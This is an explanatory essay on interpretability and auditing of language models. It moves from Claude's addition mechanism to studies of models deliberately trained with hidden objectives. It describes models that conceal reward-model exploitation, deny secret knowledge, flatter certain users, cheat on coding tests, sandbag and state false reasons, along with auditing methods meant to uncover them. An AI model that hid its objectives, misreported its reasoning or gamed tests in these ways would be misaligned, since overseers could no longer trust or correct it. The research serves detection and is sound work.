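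2. Other features respond to the last digits. They lead to a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, and then to one for a sum that ends in 5.

The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The last-digit path works like the table of one-digit sums that children memorise, but nothing in either path corresponds to carrying a one.

The same last-digit feature was active in texts not obviously about arithmetic. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model predicted the year by, in effect, adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, to get 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. An arithmetic test would not have shown that the model uses addition to complete citations.

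When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. They also traced this longer conversation and found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues think that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. Their graphs show only part of what the network does, so the researchers can't rule out a carrying step elsewhere. But Claude's description is poor evidence of such a step, because a model that imitates explanations would give the same description however it added.

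Other networks may add differently. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) examines 44 transformers trained on arithmetic and describes networks that learn and combine several precise algorithms.

The accounts of addition answer different questions, and they also forecast different mistakes:

| Account | Question it answers | Mistakes it forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| The tokeniser cuts from the left | Why does the same model do better with commas? | Errors in long sums whose pieces don't line up, and none from this cause in sums of up to three digits |
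| A rough size and an exact last digit | Why did Claude answer 95 and not 94 or 85? | Answers that are wrong by exactly ten, or about the right size with the wrong last digit |
| Error rates by length | Which of GPT-3.5's answers should a user check? | A wrong fourth digit when the answer is longer than both numbers |
| Claude's own description | How do people usually explain this sum? | More errors in sums with more carries |

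The last forecast fails for GPT-3.5, though nobody asked that model how it adds. The mechanism's forecasts follow from the two paths, since an error in one path would not change the other's contribution. Anyone could test these forecasts by collecting two-digit sums that Claude 3.5 Haiku gets wrong.

### A model with a hidden objective

Unlike someone checking a sum, an auditor who suspects that a model has a hidden objective doesn't know what to look for. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a 2025 paper by Samuel Marks and colleagues, tested whether auditors could find one. The experiment concerned reward models, programs that score a chatbot's answers during training and make systematic mistakes.

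The researchers trained a language model on invented documents about these mistakes, such as a tendency to overrate recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the mistakes and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited other mistakes that it had only read about. This is a good reason to attribute an objective to it, because a list of its trained habits would not have predicted these new exploits.

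Four teams who knew nothing about the training then looked for anything worrying in the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find it.

The result shows that access matters, but it doesn't show which kind of access matters. The three successful teams had both weights and data, and searching the data is a code-level method, since the data are part of the training recipe. One team's failure is also weak evidence of what prompting can achieve. The same people could not repeat the game once they knew the answer, so later researchers gave the auditor's job to AI agents, which can start afresh hundreds of times.

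### Asking the model or looking inside

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. For example, one model gave advice that assumed the user was a woman but said it had no information about the user's gender. Simple prompting uncovered the secrets better than examining the models' internals did. The most effective methods included prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Prefilling methods uncovered the secret more than 90% of the time in two of the three set-ups.

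Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens also helped, but less than prefilling. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into the tokens they would favour if the network stopped there. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, and then the secret may not appear in the activations. In an earlier draft, internal tools had looked much better on one set-up. The researchers traced this to training data so narrow that the secret left an unnatural mark on the activations.

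*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison, using 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was further trained not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another AI model to write many openings for the questioned model to continue as plain text, outside the chat format.

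Internal tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. After the stronger training, the tools made the agent slightly worse.

One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. A tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation helped the agent find this, while the internal tools did not. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it.

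A tool can also find the right evidence without helping the auditor. One model cheated on programming problems by writing answers that fitted only the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditing agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Part of the case against internal tools may therefore come from weaknesses in the agents that used them, and better agents could get more out of the same evidence.

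### When a model won't explain itself

These comparisons leave it unclear whether a tool reveals something new or only makes up for poor questioning. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, separated these possibilities by varying how they trained models to explain their decisions. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of those facts. Some models learned to give the true reasons for their decisions, some learned to give false ones, and the rest had no training in giving reasons.

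An AI auditor saw ten decisions by a model and had to predict others. The table shows how often its predictions were right, depending on what else it had:

| Extra information for the auditor | Models that give true reasons | Models not trained to give reasons | Models that give false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
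| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching estimates how much each fact contributed to a decision. It was the best source of information when a model's output contained no reasons or false ones, but when the stated reasons were true, asking the model was at least as good. Circuit tracing, the method used to produce attribution graphs, gave no reliable benefit.

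Zhong and colleagues also derived a limit on how much an internal tool can help. Let $D$ be the decisions the auditor has seen, $V$ the model's stated reasons, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's decision on it. For an ideal auditor,

$$\text{gain in accuracy} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

The term $I$ measures how much information the tool's output adds about the decision, beyond what the auditor already gets from the other three. If $I$ is 0.02 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), the auditor's accuracy can rise by at most 10 percentage points. If the stated reasons already give the whole rule, $I$ is zero and no tool can raise the auditor's accuracy.

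The auditor needed to know which facts the model used, and the less useful tools mostly measured something else. In one analysis, whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores but only 2% of the variation in logit-lens scores. The logit-lens scores depended much more on which fact was being scored, and they reflected what the model represented.

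Damage to the test models may also have caused some of these failures. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that Pando's training had made the models worse at ordinary conversation. They retrained 80 of the models with a gentler method. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

The researchers also trained models to make biased medical decisions, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and had an AI agent audit 163 of these models. Auditing with prompts alone worked best on models that often mentioned the bias in their written reasoning. Tools for inspecting the models' internals helped the agent find racial bias, but one of them made it worse at finding age bias.

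These experiments are a reason to start with prompts, which take little effort and are often enough, but they don't show that prompts are always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 auditing game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in which prompting alone did not reveal which models were deliberately underperforming on tests. All these researchers planted the behaviour themselves, usually with a short burst of extra training. An objective that emerged gradually during ordinary training might be harder to find by any of these methods.

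### How the levels constrain one another

*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) proposes studying networks at all three of Marr's levels and using what is learned at one to narrow the search at another. For example, we can discard an algorithm if it would give different answers from the system's or if the system's parts couldn't run it.

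GPT-3.5's behaviour narrowed the possible mechanisms for its addition before anyone had looked inside it. The mechanism has to explain why the fourth digits were wrong and why carries had no effect. Carrying column by column, with some chance of a slip at each carry, explains neither.

For Claude, the constraint worked in the other direction. He et al. illustrate Marr's levels with Marr's cash register example, in which the machine adds the last digits first and carries if their sum is too large. Claude described its own method the same way. This method and the two paths both give 95, so a correct answer can't show which one Claude used, but the features are evidence for the two paths.

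In 2009, the philosopher William Bechtel described this kind of work as looking "down, around, and up": down at a mechanism's parts, around at how they are organised, and up at the setting in which the mechanism works. In Claude, researchers looking down find the feature for 6 and 9, and looking around, they find that it works alongside an estimate of the sum's size. Looking up matters because the same kind of feature can have different effects depending on the setting. Claude's addition features lead it to say 9 when the prompt is 4 + 5, but when the prompt is (4 + 5) × 3, they pass the 9 to a later step, and Claude answers 27.

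*Comments on William Bechtel's “Looking down, around, and up”* (2009) adds that a mechanism's organisation may be so closely tied to its surroundings that people have to study the two together. The way GPT-3.5 adds numbers is a good example, because its mistakes depend on both the weights and the tokeniser.

Williams and colleagues recommend Bechtel's approach for neural networks and doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating any of these as the only real mechanism. Similarly, the best way to divide a network may depend on whether someone wants to control its output or detect deception.

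He and his colleagues use deception as their own example, arguing that interpretability researchers have concentrated on circuits and neglected earlier questions, such as what counts as a lie by an AI system and when lying would serve the system's purpose. AuditBench shows why that matters. One of its tools pushed models' activations in a direction labelled "honesty", and the models often confessed to faults they didn't have. The agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. The label came from comparing honest and dishonest answers, which evidently wasn't enough to make the models' confessions true.

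Craver and Bechtel argue in *Top-down causation without top-down causes* that statements about causes acting between levels combine ordinary causation with the relation between a whole and its parts. On that view, the features behind a hidden objective are part of what having the objective consists in. Explanations at the two levels therefore don't compete, and an auditor who finds the features hasn't shown that the objective had no effect.

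The next table matches some common questions with the level that has given the best answers so far.

| Question | Most informative level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Why did a product get worse when its weights stayed the same? | Code | Anthropic traced Claude Code's decline to changes in the harness, including a bug that erased earlier reasoning |
| Which tasks will an architecture handle badly on longer inputs? | Code | Yang and colleagues predicted which formal languages transformers would fail on |
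| What does a ranking system show people? | Behaviour | Gauthier and colleagues measured political differences that X's published formula doesn't mention |
| How likely is a rare failure after release? | Behaviour | Jones and colleagues estimated this from tests without failures, often to within a factor of ten |
| Which rule has a network learned, if its training settings are unfamiliar? | Mechanism | Li and colleagues made better forecasts from attention than from hyperparameters |
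| Is this answer to an unusual prompt likely to be right? | Mechanism, if anyone has found it | Huang and colleagues' swaps gave the best forecasts in 8 of 10 changed settings |
| What is a model hiding? | Behaviour first, then mechanism or training data | Sheshadri and colleagues did best with prompts, but Zhong and colleagues gained from an internal tool when models gave no reasons or false ones |
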